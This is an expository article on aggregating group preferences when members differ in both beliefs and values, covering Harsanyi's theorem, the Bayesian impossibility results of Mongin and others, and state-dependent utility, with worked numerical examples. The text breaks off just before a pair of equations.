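# Group decisions when members disagree about both probabilities and values: the Pareto impossibility results and the ways around them

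## Beliefs, values and the Pareto principle

The theory of preference aggregation under uncertainty studies how a group should rank its options when nobody can be sure how they will turn out. The members may be citizens, states, experts advising a minister, or conflicting parts of one mind. Each member has beliefs about what is likely to happen and values that determine how good or bad they consider the possible results. Councillors deciding on a flood barrier, for example, may disagree about how likely a flood is and about whether a ruined high street would be worse than a tax rise. If the members share their beliefs, the group can act like one rational agent, with a single set of beliefs and a single set of values, and still follow its members whenever they all prefer the same option. A theorem from 1955 gives the form that the group's values must then take. When members differ in both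 beliefs and values, a family of impossibility theorems shows that the group generally cannot do both.

For a long time, economists who studied social welfare ignored uncertainty. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, observe that the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which link competitive markets to efficient allocations, assume that buyers and sellers are certain of what they trade and agree about it. They read Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 the same way, since nobody in it doubts what the alternatives being ranked are. The economist John Harsanyi was an exception, addressing uncertainty in two papers. The second, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), contains the theorem from which most later work starts.

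### Acts, states and expected utility

The probabilities in roulette are given, but bettors on a horse race have to supply their own. Economists call the first case risk and the second uncertainty, although these terms don't fit ordinary English well.

The standard model of uncertainty is the one that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. A *state* of the world settles everything the decision-maker is unsure about, such as whether the river floods this winter. An *outcome* is what the decision-maker ends up with. An *act* is an option described by the outcome it yields in each state. Building the barrier, for instance, is the act that yields "higher taxes, dry high street" if the river floods and "higher taxes, nothing gained" if it does not. (Many authors write "consequence" for outcome and "prospect" for act.)

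An agent who maximizes *subjective expected utility*, or SEU, attaches a probability q(s) to each state and a utility V(x) to each outcome, and ranks acts by the probability-weighted average. With two states, an act g that yields x₁ in state 1 and x₂ in state 2 gets the value

V(g) = q(s₁)V(x₁) + q(s₂)V(x₂).

The table shows the calculation for one member choosing between two acts, with numbers from Mongin and Pivato.

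| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Utility of act g | 20 | −10 | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 |
| Utility of act g′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This member prefers g. Someone with the same utilities who gave state 1 a probability below one third would prefer g′, and so would someone with the same probabilities who assigned the bad outcome a utility of −40. We therefore cannot tell from a single choice between two acts whether beliefs or values explain it.

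Savage showed that a complete ranking of acts can determine an agent's probabilities. He started from the agent's preferences over acts alone and imposed seven axioms on them. One is that the preferences form a complete and consistent ordering. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that states in which two acts yield the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. An agent whose preferences satisfy all seven axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility. A simple bet shows how preferences can reveal a probability. Suppose a person would rather win a prize if the river floods than if it stays within its banks. Because the prize is the same either way, the person must consider a flood more likely than no flood.

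Exactly one probability function fits the agent's preferences, but many utility functions do. If V fits, the others that fit are those of the form aV + b, where a is positive and b is any number. These can differ in unit and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Multiplying the utilities in the table by 3 and adding 5 changes the expected values to 29 and 5, and g still has the higher one.

Because the probability is unique, two members with different probabilities must have different preferences. Because the utility scale is partly arbitrary, two members' utilities have no common unit, so any rule that adds them must also fix how many of Ann's units count as much as one of Bob's. To get a unique probability, Savage had to assume that an agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state. Mongin and Pivato doubt that this always holds. They suggest that in a state where global warming had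 nearly destroyed life on earth, a person might no longer care which of two income distributions society had, even if they cared a good deal in normal times.

### The Pareto principle

The other ingredient is the Pareto principle, a rule about respecting unanimity named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) sets out several versions, which differ in strength. *Pareto indifference* requires the group to be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The *weak* Pareto principle requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever every member strictly prefers it. The *strong* principle includes Pareto indifference and also requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever at least one member strictly prefers it and no member thinks it worse.

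The Pareto principle concerns preferences, which Mongin distinguishes from votes and from welfare. Electors may all vote, for strategic reasons, for a candidate whom some of them like less than a rival, and the principle does not apply to such an election. A smoker can prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for the smoker all things considered. A rule that the group should choose whatever is better for everyone is therefore a separate principle, even if much of the Pareto principle's appeal comes from people confusing the two.

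Under uncertainty, a group must also choose when to look for unanimity. The *ex ante* Pareto principle applies to acts, before the uncertainty resolves. If every councillor prefers building the barrier to not building it, so must the council, even if they disagree about the odds of a flood. The *ex post* principle applies to outcomes, once the state is known. If every councillor prefers "higher taxes, dry high street" to "lower taxes, ruined high street", the council must rank those two outcomes the same way. An outcome can be treated as an act that yields it in every state, so a group that accepts the ex ante principle for all acts also accepts the ex post principle, but a group can accept the ex post principle without accepting the ex ante one. Economists also use "ex post" for a method of ranking acts, in which a planner combines the members' utilities for outcomes and then weights the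 states by probabilities that need not match any member's.

The ex ante principle is the more contentious of the two because it applies whenever the members agree, even if their agreement rests on contradictory beliefs.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi worked with risk. The objects to be ranked are *lotteries*, lists of outcomes with probabilities attached, and everyone takes the probabilities as given. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown in the 1940s which axioms make a person rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose each of n members satisfies those axioms, with utility functions U₁ to Uₙ, and the group satisfies them too, with utility function W. Suppose also that Pareto indifference holds. Then there are constants such that, for every lottery,

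W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

Under the theorem, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, even though none of the assumptions involves addition. The group therefore cannot multiply the members' utilities or consider only its worst-off member.

The signs of the weights depend on which form of the Pareto principle the group accepts, as Pivato summarizes in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign, so the group could count a member's satisfaction as a bad thing. If the group must also rank p at least as high as q whenever every member does, the weights can be chosen to be non-negative, and under the strong Pareto principle they can be chosen to be positive. The weights need not be unique. If two members and the group all have the same utility function, weights of ½ and ½ describe the group's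 utility correctly, and so do 2 and −1. Once everyone's utility scale is fixed, the weights are unique if, for each member, there is a pair of lotteries between which that member has a preference and all the others are indifferent.

*Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) gives a short proof based on a picture that helps explain why the sum appears. With two members, each lottery is a point on a graph, with the first member's expected utility on one axis and the second member's on the other. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, the combined lottery lies halfway between their points, and other odds give the rest of the line segment between them. The attainable points therefore form a convex set, a region without dents or holes.

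Two lotteries at the same point leave both members indifferent, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the position of the point and can be pictured as a height above the sheet. Since the group also maximizes expected utility, the height at any mixture of two lotteries must be the weighted average of their heights, with the mixture's probabilities as weights. A surface that curved anywhere would break this condition, so the surface must be a flat plane, and the equation of a plane is a weighted sum plus a constant. The strong Pareto principle adds that the plane rises whenever one member gains and the other does not lose. The same argument holds in more dimensions for more than two members.

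Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, reach the sum by a different route. In their example, Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, and each cares only about their own fruit. Each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. If Ann is indifferent between an apple for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, her utility for an apple is 0.7. Bob's utility for a strawberry, measured the same way, is, say, 0.5. (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use letters, and these numbers are only for illustration.) The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. What should it be if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

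Toss a fair coin and compare two lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | Ann apple, Bob strawberry | Ann coconut, Bob coconut |
| Lottery M | Ann apple, Bob coconut | Ann coconut, Bob strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. Neither minds which lottery they face, so by Pareto indifference the group does not mind either. Its expected utilities for L and M must be equal. Coconuts for both count for nothing and the halves cancel, which leaves

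W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).

The problem has split into one part about Ann and another about Bob. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake, so the group must share her indifference between the apple and the 70% chance of a banana. If the group values "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob" at 0.4 on its own scale, then "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If it values "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob" at 0.6, Bob's strawberry contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" is worth 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58. The group has multiplied Ann's utility by 0.4 and Bob's by 0.6 and added the results. The theorem does not determine these weights, which express how the group trades Ann's gains against Bob's and would differ for a group with other priorities.

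This argument assumes that any fruit for Ann can be combined with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi's proof needed a similar assumption, which he did not state, as the philosopher Michael Resnik noticed in 1983. The theorem holds without it, as shown by the geometric proof and by Border's (1985) proof in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend the weighted sum to members who are unsure of their own tastes and hold several utility functions at once.

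Harsanyi took the result as support for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best option is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem are numbers built to represent choices between lotteries, and may not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, and point out that if utility were the square root of well-being, two people with five units of well-being each would have a higher total utility than one person with ten and another with zero, although the sum of well-being is the same. The objection matters less for group decisions, because a committee that wants only a consistent ranking can use the weighted sum of utilities without deciding what well-being is.

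### Where the shared probabilities come in

In the fruit example, Ann and Bob both knew the coin was fair, and in the geometric proof, a mixture of two lotteries had the same odds for everybody. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's setting assumes all members face the same lotteries and agree on their probabilities, so members can differ in tastes but not in beliefs. Gilboa and his coauthors find this rather restrictive, because much disagreement is about what will work. Most people want peace and prosperity, for example, but have very different ideas of how to get them.

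If "the river floods this winter" replaces "heads", L and M become acts in Savage's sense. Ann puts the chance of a flood at 0.5 and Bob puts it at 0.8, so the same act is a different lottery for each of them. Ann is still indifferent, since she gets her apple in a flood under either act. Bob gets his strawberry in a flood under L and in a dry winter under M, so L is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to him and M only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and he strictly prefers L. Pareto indifference no longer applies to the pair, so it cannot justify the step that split the group's utility into Ann's part and Bob's part.

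The strong Pareto principle still applies, and it requires the group to prefer L. If the group keeps its earlier outcome values, it prefers L only when its own probability of a flood is above one half. So a principle about respecting preferences also constrains what the group can believe about the river. Other pairs of acts add further constraints, and the impossibility theorems show that in general no single probability can satisfy them all.

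## Why no single belief and utility can respect every unanimous preference

When Ann and Bob disagreed about the river, the strong Pareto principle limited what the group could believe about it. The contradiction between such limits is easiest to show in a setting where a coin toss can combine two acts into a third, like the one Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. In their setting, an act yields a lottery in each state instead of a fixed outcome. The members may disagree about the chance of a flood, but they all know the odds of every lottery. A half-and-half mixture of acts f and g yields, in each state, a fair coin toss between f's lottery and g's lottery. Every member values the mixture exactly halfway between f and g, whatever chance they give a flood.

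Mongin gives a practical case in this setting in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. An insurer consults a panel of experts about a new insurance policy but does not know how to elicit probabilities from them, so it can only ask which versions of the policy each expert prefers and build a ranking from the answers. It seems natural to require that the insurer's ranking follow the experts wherever they are unanimous. It also seems natural to require that the ranking be as coherent as theirs, which here means *Bayesian*. A Bayesian ranking orders acts by expected utility, using one probability function and one utility function.

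### The proof for two members

Ann has probability function p₁ and utility function u₁, Bob has p₂ and u₂, and the group has p₀ and u₀. Ann's expected utility from act f is U₁(f), the sum of p₁(s)u₁(f(s)) over all states s. U₂(f) and U₀(f) are the corresponding expected utilities for Bob and the group. For now, we assume only one Pareto condition, Pareto indifference.

Because a coin toss can now mix acts, the geometric argument behind Harsanyi's theorem works for them as it did for lotteries. For some constants a, b and c, and for every act,

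U₀(f) = aU₁(f) + bU₂(f) + c.

The group therefore has to rank acts by an *own-belief weighted sum*, in which Ann's expected utility uses her probabilities and Bob's uses his. The problem arises only when we also require this sum to be the expected utility of a single agent.

Choose any outcome as a baseline, and let all three utility scales start from zero there. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so this assumes nothing of substance, and it removes c. Now take the act that yields outcome x if state s occurs and the baseline otherwise. Only state s contributes to its expected utility, so the equation becomes

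p₀(s)u₀(x) = a·p₁(s)u₁(x) + b·p₂(s)u₂(x),

and it must hold for every state and every outcome.

Each side of the equation can be written as a table with a row for each state and a column for each outcome. On the left-hand side, each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, so all the rows are multiples of a single row and the table has *rank one*. The right-hand side is the sum of two rank-one tables, one for Ann and one for Bob. This sum has rank two, and so cannot equal the left-hand side, unless their beliefs coincide, their utilities are proportional or one of the weights is zero.

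A few lines of algebra confirm the list of exceptions. Add up the equation over all the states. Probabilities sum to one, which leaves u₀(x) = a·u₁(x) + b·u₂(x). Substituting this for u₀(x) and collecting terms gives

a[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + b[p₀(s) − p₂(s)]u₂(x) = 0.

Suppose neither utility function is a multiple of the other. Then the two terms cannot cancel for every outcome, so both coefficients must be zero in every state. If a is not zero, p₀ equals p₁, and if b is not zero, p₀ equals p₂. Ann and Bob have different beliefs, so at least one of them has a weight of zero. They cannot both have a weight of zero, because the group would then be indifferent between all acts. The group's beliefs and values are therefore those of one member.

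Under Pareto indifference alone, the remaining weight could be negative, and the group would then reverse all of that member's preferences. Weak Pareto rules this out, provided there is at least one pair of acts that both members rank the same way. Strong Pareto rules out every expected utility ranking for the group. If the group's ranking is Ann's, for example, the group is indifferent whenever she is, but strong Pareto requires it to follow Bob's preference in those cases. Letting Bob break Ann's ties would satisfy strong Pareto, but no expected utility function represents such a ranking.

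### A worked example

Suppose there is one banana. Either Ann gets it, or Bob gets it, or both of them get coconuts, which is the baseline. Ann's utility is 1 if she gets the banana and 0 if Bob does, and Bob's utilities are the other way round. Ann puts the chance of a flood at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.2. With a weight of 1 for each of them, the right-hand side of the equation gives this table:

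| | Ann gets the banana | Bob gets the banana |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No flood | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If each entry were a row number times a column number, the two diagonals would have the same product, but their products are 0.64 and 0.04. The difference, 0.6, is the table's *determinant*, and a two-by-two table has rank one only if its determinant is zero. Changing the weights does not help, because multiplying Ann's column by a and Bob's by b makes the determinant 0.6ab, which is zero only if a or b is zero.

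When the group bets, it treats a flood as four times as likely as no flood in Ann's column, but only a quarter as likely in Bob's. Pareto indifference forces this on the group. When two acts differ only in Ann's chances of a banana, Bob is indifferent between them, so Ann's odds decide the group's preference. Likewise, Bob's odds decide it when only his chances differ. The group therefore cannot be maximizing expected utility, because that requires using the same odds of a flood whatever the prize.

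Averaging Ann's and Bob's probabilities and utilities seems the obvious compromise. It gives a flood probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.5 for either of them getting the banana. The group can use these averages to compare two acts. Under the river act, Ann gets the banana if the river floods and Bob gets it otherwise, but there is a 10% chance that the banana spoils and both get coconuts. Under the coin act, a fair coin decides who gets the banana.

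| | Ann | Bob | Averaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| River act | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Coin act | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both members prefer the river act, but the group chooses the coin when it averages their probabilities and utilities. Gilboa and colleagues report that Howard Raiffa described the same pattern in 1968 for a panel of experts. All the experts may prefer one option while their average probabilities and average utilities favour another, and Raiffa thought the group should follow the averages. The proof implies that any other compromise between Ann and Bob will also go against a preference they share between some pair of acts.

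The impossibility holds however small the disagreement is. In this example, the determinant is the gap between the two flood probabilities multiplied by ab, so if Ann said 0.51 and Bob said 0.49, it would be 0.02ab, which is still not zero. But the size of the gap does affect how much the group can lose by averaging. On the scale where a banana is worth 1, the averaged group can go against a unanimous preference only if the members' expected gains average no more than the gap. That allows losses of up to 0.6 in the original example but only 0.02 when the members nearly agree. Small disagreements may therefore matter little to a group that can tolerate small violations of the Pareto principle. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) proves a similar impossibility for members who have no exact probabilities but regard many as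 plausible to different degrees.

### Compromises between two Bayesians

In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish published a theorem about two Bayesian agents who differ in both beliefs and values. The only Bayesian rankings that agree with all the strict preferences the agents share are the two agents' own.

Surprisingly, the group cannot compromise by moving gradually from Ann's position to Bob's as Bob's influence grows. If it moves only part of the way, in its beliefs, its values or both, it will go against some preference that Ann and Bob share. To respect every shared preference, it must adopt either Ann's position or Bob's in full.

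Mongin shows that, with two members, the problem arises exactly when their probabilities differ and their utilities, after rescaling, are neither the same nor exactly opposite. Under weak Pareto, the group's ranking must then match one member's, and under strong Pareto no Bayesian group ranking exists. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, find that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive even if the value of an outcome can vary with the state.

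### Rules that treat beliefs and values separately

Seidenfeld and his coauthors considered two agents with given beliefs and values. A constitution, by contrast, has to work for members whose opinions nobody knows in advance. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, studied rules of this more general sort, which take the members' probabilities and utilities and return a probability function and a utility function for the group. They imposed three conditions:

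- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values depend only on the members' values.
- The rule for beliefs respects unanimity.
- The group's decisions are always Pareto optimal, so it never chooses an option when everyone prefers another that is available.

Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that every such rule has a belief dictator, a member whose probabilities the group adopts whatever the others think.

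For two members, the proof above shows that a group cannot combine beliefs and values separately and satisfy the Pareto principle unless it always adopts one member's probabilities. A government would be separating them if it asked its scientists how likely a flood is and its voters how much they mind one, without letting either group influence the other's question. Suppose one office combines the beliefs, another combines the values, and they never communicate. When Ann's and Bob's utilities are the banana values, the values office has to return Ann's utility function or Bob's, because it doesn't know their beliefs and those beliefs might differ. Suppose it returns Ann's. Whenever their beliefs do differ, the group's probability must then be Ann's as well, because only Ann's complete position or Bob's satisfies the Pareto principle. When their beliefs agree, unanimity gives the same answer.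 So with these utilities the beliefs office must always adopt Ann's probabilities, and since it never sees the utilities, it must do the same for all other utilities.

### Mongin's theorems in Savage's framework

In *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, Mongin (1995) did without the coin, the lotteries and the rule. He took a single profile, meaning one list of members with given preferences, and assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms. Savage's outcomes can be anything, so there is no lottery to mix two acts. But one of Savage's axioms implies that any event with positive probability can be split into two parts that each have positive probability. Events can therefore be made as fine as one likes and used in place of a coin. However much the members disagree about floods, there is always an event to which they all give a probability of exactly one half.

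Mongin found that, given the own-belief weighted sum, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, and its probability must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. Multiplying these two sums produces cross terms, such as Ann's probability times Bob's utility. The own-belief weighted sum pairs each member's probability only with that member's own utility, so the cross terms must vanish or cancel out.

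With more than two members, the condition that they "differ" has to be stronger. Their probability functions are *linearly independent* if none is a weighted sum of the others. Their utility functions are *affinely independent* if none is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. When the outcomes include lotteries, affine independence means that for each member there is a pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference. This is the same condition that made the weights in Harsanyi's theorem unique. Ann and Bob satisfy it because each cares only about their own fruit.

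A *probability dictator* is a member whose probability function matches the group's, and a *utility dictator* is a member whose utility function matches the group's up to the choice of unit and zero point. The table gives the results as Mongin proved them for Anscombe and Aumann's setting. They parallel the results for Savage's setting.

| What is independent | Pareto indifference | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
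|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | A utility dictator, possibly with the utilities reversed | A utility dictator | Possible only if all members' utilities are the same or opposite |
| Utilities | A probability dictator | A probability dictator | Possible only if all members' probabilities are the same |
| Both | One member is both, possibly with the utilities reversed | One member is both | Impossible |

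In Savage's framework, weak Pareto leads to dictatorship only if the members agree about something, such as how to rank a particular pair of outcomes, because weak Pareto applies only to unanimous strict preferences. When outcomes include lotteries, affine independence of the utilities guarantees some agreement by itself, which Mongin calls a "rather curious consequence". For each member, there is a pair of lotteries between which that member has a strict preference and all the others are indifferent. Every member therefore prefers an equal-chance mixture of the better lotteries from these pairs to an equal-chance mixture of the worse ones. In Mongin's later, informal account of the proof, the technical assumptions ensure that the Pareto principle applies to at least one agreement in which the members have the same reasons and at least one in which their reasons conflict.

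"Dictator" has a weaker meaning in Mongin's theorems than in Hylland and Zeckhauser's, where the group's beliefs would change if the dictator's did. Mongin's theorems concern a single profile, so they show that the group's probability function coincides with some member's, but not what the group would do if the members changed their minds. A procedure could adopt Ann's beliefs on Monday and Bob's on Tuesday, after both had revised their opinions, without violating any condition of the 1995 theorem. Several members can also be probability dictators at once. If 99 members of a committee share a belief and one dissents, and their utilities are affinely independent, the group can adopt the belief of the 99 and give all of them positive weight, but the dissenter must then have a weight of zero.

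### When beliefs or tastes are dependent

The theorems do not apply to some profiles because the members' beliefs or tastes are not independent. If Ann and Bob want the same things, the group can keep their common utility function and average their probabilities (*linear pooling*). If they have the same beliefs, the group can use Harsanyi's weighted sum of their utilities. More surprisingly, the theorems also do not apply when Ann and Bob have opposite tastes.

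Suppose Bob's utility for every outcome is minus Ann's. Ann puts the chance of a flood at 0.6 and Bob puts it at 0.4, so p₁ = (0.6, 0.4) and p₂ = (0.4, 0.6). Give Ann a weight of 2 and Bob a weight of 1. Because Bob's utilities are the reverse of Ann's, his term has a minus sign when written in terms of u₁, and the table becomes

2(0.6, 0.4)u₁ − (0.4, 0.6)u₁ = (0.8, 0.2)u₁.

This is a product, so the group is Bayesian, with a flood probability of 0.8 and Ann's utility function. Since both weights are positive, it also satisfies strong Pareto. Consider a bet that is worth 10 to Ann if the river floods and −10 if it does not. Ann expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Bob's utilities are the opposite of Ann's and he gives a flood a probability of 0.4, so he expects to gain 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 10 = 2. The group expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so it prefers the bet to no bet, as Ann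 and Bob both do.

Few people would call this a compromise, because the group has adopted Ann's values entirely and is more confident of a flood than either member. With weights of 11 and 1 its flood probability would be 0.62, and with weights of 3 and 1 it would be 0.7. As Bob's weight rises towards Ann's, the group's belief moves further from his. At weights of 1.5 and 1 the group is certain of a flood. If the weights are closer than that, the formula gives one of the states a negative probability, so there is no solution. If Bob's weight is the larger one, the group adopts his values and its flood probability is at most 0.4, so no choice of weights puts the group's probability between the members' estimates.

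A more attractive exception appears when the group has more members. Add two people to the banana example who get no fruit themselves. Carol wants Ann to have the banana but shares Bob's belief that the chance of a flood is 0.2. Dan wants Bob to have it but shares Ann's belief that the chance is 0.8. If all four have a weight of 1, every entry in the table is 1:

| | Ann gets the banana | Bob gets the banana |
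|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 |
| No flood | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |

The determinant is zero, and the averaged group, which uses a flood probability of 0.5 and gives Ann's and Bob's utilities equal weight, satisfies strong Pareto. Carol and Dan supply the missing cross terms, since Carol combines Bob's probability with Ann's utility and Dan combines Ann's probability with Bob's utility. The preference that averaging violated before is also no longer unanimous. Ann and Bob still prefer the river act to the coin act, but Carol and Dan prefer the coin act because the river act is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to each of them.

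This solution works only for certain weights. If Carol's weight is c and Dan's is d, the determinant is 0.6(ab − cd), so the product of Ann's and Bob's weights must equal the product of Carol's and Dan's. A group that wanted to double Ann's weight would also have to double Carol's or Dan's, or halve Bob's. If Dan left, d would be zero, so Ann's or Bob's weight would have to be zero again.

For two members, then, the impossibility covers practically every real disagreement about both beliefs and values. Mongin acknowledges that with three or more the assumptions become "more technical, less interpretable". The probabilities of n members can be linearly independent only if there are at least n states, and their utilities can be affinely independent only if there are at least n + 1 outcomes. A parliament of 300 that distinguishes ten scenarios and twenty results cannot satisfy either condition.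 The general theorems therefore leave open whether any set of positive weights would work for it. That depends on how beliefs and values are distributed among its members. Simple averaging works if beliefs and values are uncorrelated, as they are among Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, but not if the people who most fear floods also think floods most likely.

If a group is dividing things among people who each care about their own share, and the shares can vary separately, the people's utilities are affinely independent no matter how many people there are. The group must then give zero weight to anyone whose probabilities differ even slightly from its own.

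## Adding up expected utilities under each member's own beliefs

A group that refuses to go against any unanimous preference can drop the demand that it act like a single Bayesian. It then takes the own-belief weighted sum as its objective and ranks every act f by

W(f) = Σᵢ aᵢ Σₛ pᵢ(s)uᵢ(f(s)),

where aᵢ is the weight of member i. If all the weights are positive, strong Pareto holds automatically, since W rises whenever one member's expected utility rises and nobody else's falls. Nobody's weight has to be zero, however much the members disagree, and the group can move gradually from Ann's position to Bob's as the weights change.

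### What stays coherent and what does not

W gives each act a number, so the group's preferences are transitive. They also satisfy the *independence* axiom, which says that if the group prefers f to g, it must also prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h. Each member values a coin toss between two acts at the average of the acts' values, so the toss's W is also the average of the two acts' W. W is also a sum over states, so a state in which two acts yield the same outcome doesn't affect how the group ranks them, as the sure-thing principle requires.

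The group gives up *state-independence*, the requirement that an agent rank outcomes the same way in every state. In the single-banana example, with a weight of 1 for each member, a banana for Ann adds 0.8 to the sum in a flood and a banana for Bob adds 0.2. In a dry winter the numbers are reversed. The group therefore wants Ann to have the banana if the river floods and Bob to have it otherwise, although each of them wants it in both states. That act amounts to a bet between Ann and Bob on the flood, and it is worth 1.6 to the group, while giving the banana to either of them for certain is worth 1.

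Savage also required that an agent's choice of which event to stake a prize on should not depend on the prize. The group breaks this rule too, because the odds it gives to a flood depend on whether the prize is Ann's banana or Bob's. Savage numbered state-independence P3 and the axiom about prizes P4. In *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Chambers and Hayashi (2006) argue that either axiom alone is incompatible with strong Pareto.

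Changing the weights can hide the first violation but doesn't remove it. If Ann's weight is 5, a banana for her beats a banana for Bob in both states, by 4 to 0.2 in a flood and by 1 to 0.8 in a dry winter. But if she gets only a one-in-ten chance of a banana, that chance beats Bob's banana in a flood, by 0.4 to 0.2, and loses to it in a dry winter, by 0.1 to 0.8. The group can also violate state-by-state dominance by preferring one act to another even when, by its own ranking of certain outcomes, the second is at least as good in every state.

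Another option is to keep state-independence and weaken the independence axiom. Nakamura reports that Zuber tried a much weaker version of independence in 2016 and found that respecting everyone's preferences was still difficult. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* summarizes Chambers and Hayashi's result that a group can respect everyone's preferences if it drops P3 and P4 but keeps the sure-thing principle. The group's preferences then take the form of *state-dependent expected utility*, in which the value of an outcome may vary with the state.

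### One ranking, any belief

Calling this expected utility suggests that the group has probabilities. It has too many. Choose any probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and define

v(s,x) = [Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ(s)uᵢ(x)] / q(s).

The expected value of v under q is the sum of q(s)v(s,f(s)) over the states. q(s) cancels in every term, leaving W(f). The table shows this calculation for the banana with two choices of q.

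| | Ann gets it, flood | Bob gets it, flood | Ann gets it, no flood | Bob gets it, no flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to W | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| v if q(flood) = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| v if q(flood) = 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

For the act that gives Ann the banana in a flood and Bob the banana otherwise, the first choice of q gives 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.6, and the second gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The two also agree about every other act, so the group's behaviour could not favour one over the other. Under the first, the group thinks a flood is as likely as not and values each person's banana four times as much in the state that person thinks more likely. Under the second, it shares Ann's belief and values Bob's banana sixteen times as much in a dry winter as in a flood.

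For an ordinary Savage agent, we avoid this problem by choosing the only q for which v does not vary with the state. Ann and Bob's group has no such q, because the table of contributions has rank two.

Even for a single person, that way of choosing is partly a convention. Mongin points out that an agent who satisfies state-independence also has infinitely many state-dependent representations, each with its own probability. Ann's 0.8 is her probability only if we assume that a banana is worth as much to her in a flood as in a dry winter. The own-belief weighted sum doesn't depend on this assumption, since it uses each member's probability and utility only as a product. An insurer that can't elicit probabilities can therefore still apply the sum to experts' rankings, once it has decided how much weight to give each expert. Mongin considers it a definite advantage that the sum requires so little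 information.

### Pinning the probabilities down

Mongin (1998), in *The paradox of the Bayesian experts and state-dependent utility theory*, asked whether state-dependent utilities would solve the insurer's problem. There are good independent reasons for allowing them. In the standard example, the agent lives in some states and dies in others, and few people would value money equally in both.

If the members and the group may all have unrestricted state-dependent utilities, the paradox disappears. The own-belief weighted sum then satisfies every Pareto condition and belongs to the same broad class of preferences as the members' own. Mongin calls this resolution "mathematically trivial", but he considers it less trivial that, under Pareto indifference, no other group ranking in the class will do. He rejects the resolution as a defence of Bayesianism, writing that "Bayesianism vanishes at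 the same time as the paradox", because an agent whose preferences fit every probability has no meaningful belief. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* gives a similar diagnosis for two agents: merely dropping state-independence produces a continuum of compromises but leaves each agent's probability and utility badly underdetermined.

Both works test a version of Bayesianism that keeps its beliefs, using a method that Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind published in 1983. The method supplements an agent's actual preferences with those the agent would have if the states had certain stipulated probabilities.

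Suppose a homeowner is indifferent between getting a pump if the winter is dry and getting a one-in-six chance of a pump if the river floods. The pump then counts six times as much in a flood, but we don't know whether this is because the homeowner expects a flood or because pumps are more useful in one. If the homeowner, when asked to treat the two states as equally likely, is indifferent at a one-in-four chance instead, the pump is worth four times as much in a flood. The remaining factor of 1.5 must come from beliefs, so the homeowner considers a flood 1.5 times as likely as a dry winter, which gives a flood a probability of 0.6.

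Mongin doubts that people can always make sense of preferences based on a probability that isn't theirs, but he thinks the alternative methods have problems at least as serious. He then applies the Pareto principle to both the actual and the hypothetical preferences. With pᵢ and vᵢ for member i's probabilities and state-dependent utilities, and p₀ and v₀ for the group's, this gives two equations:

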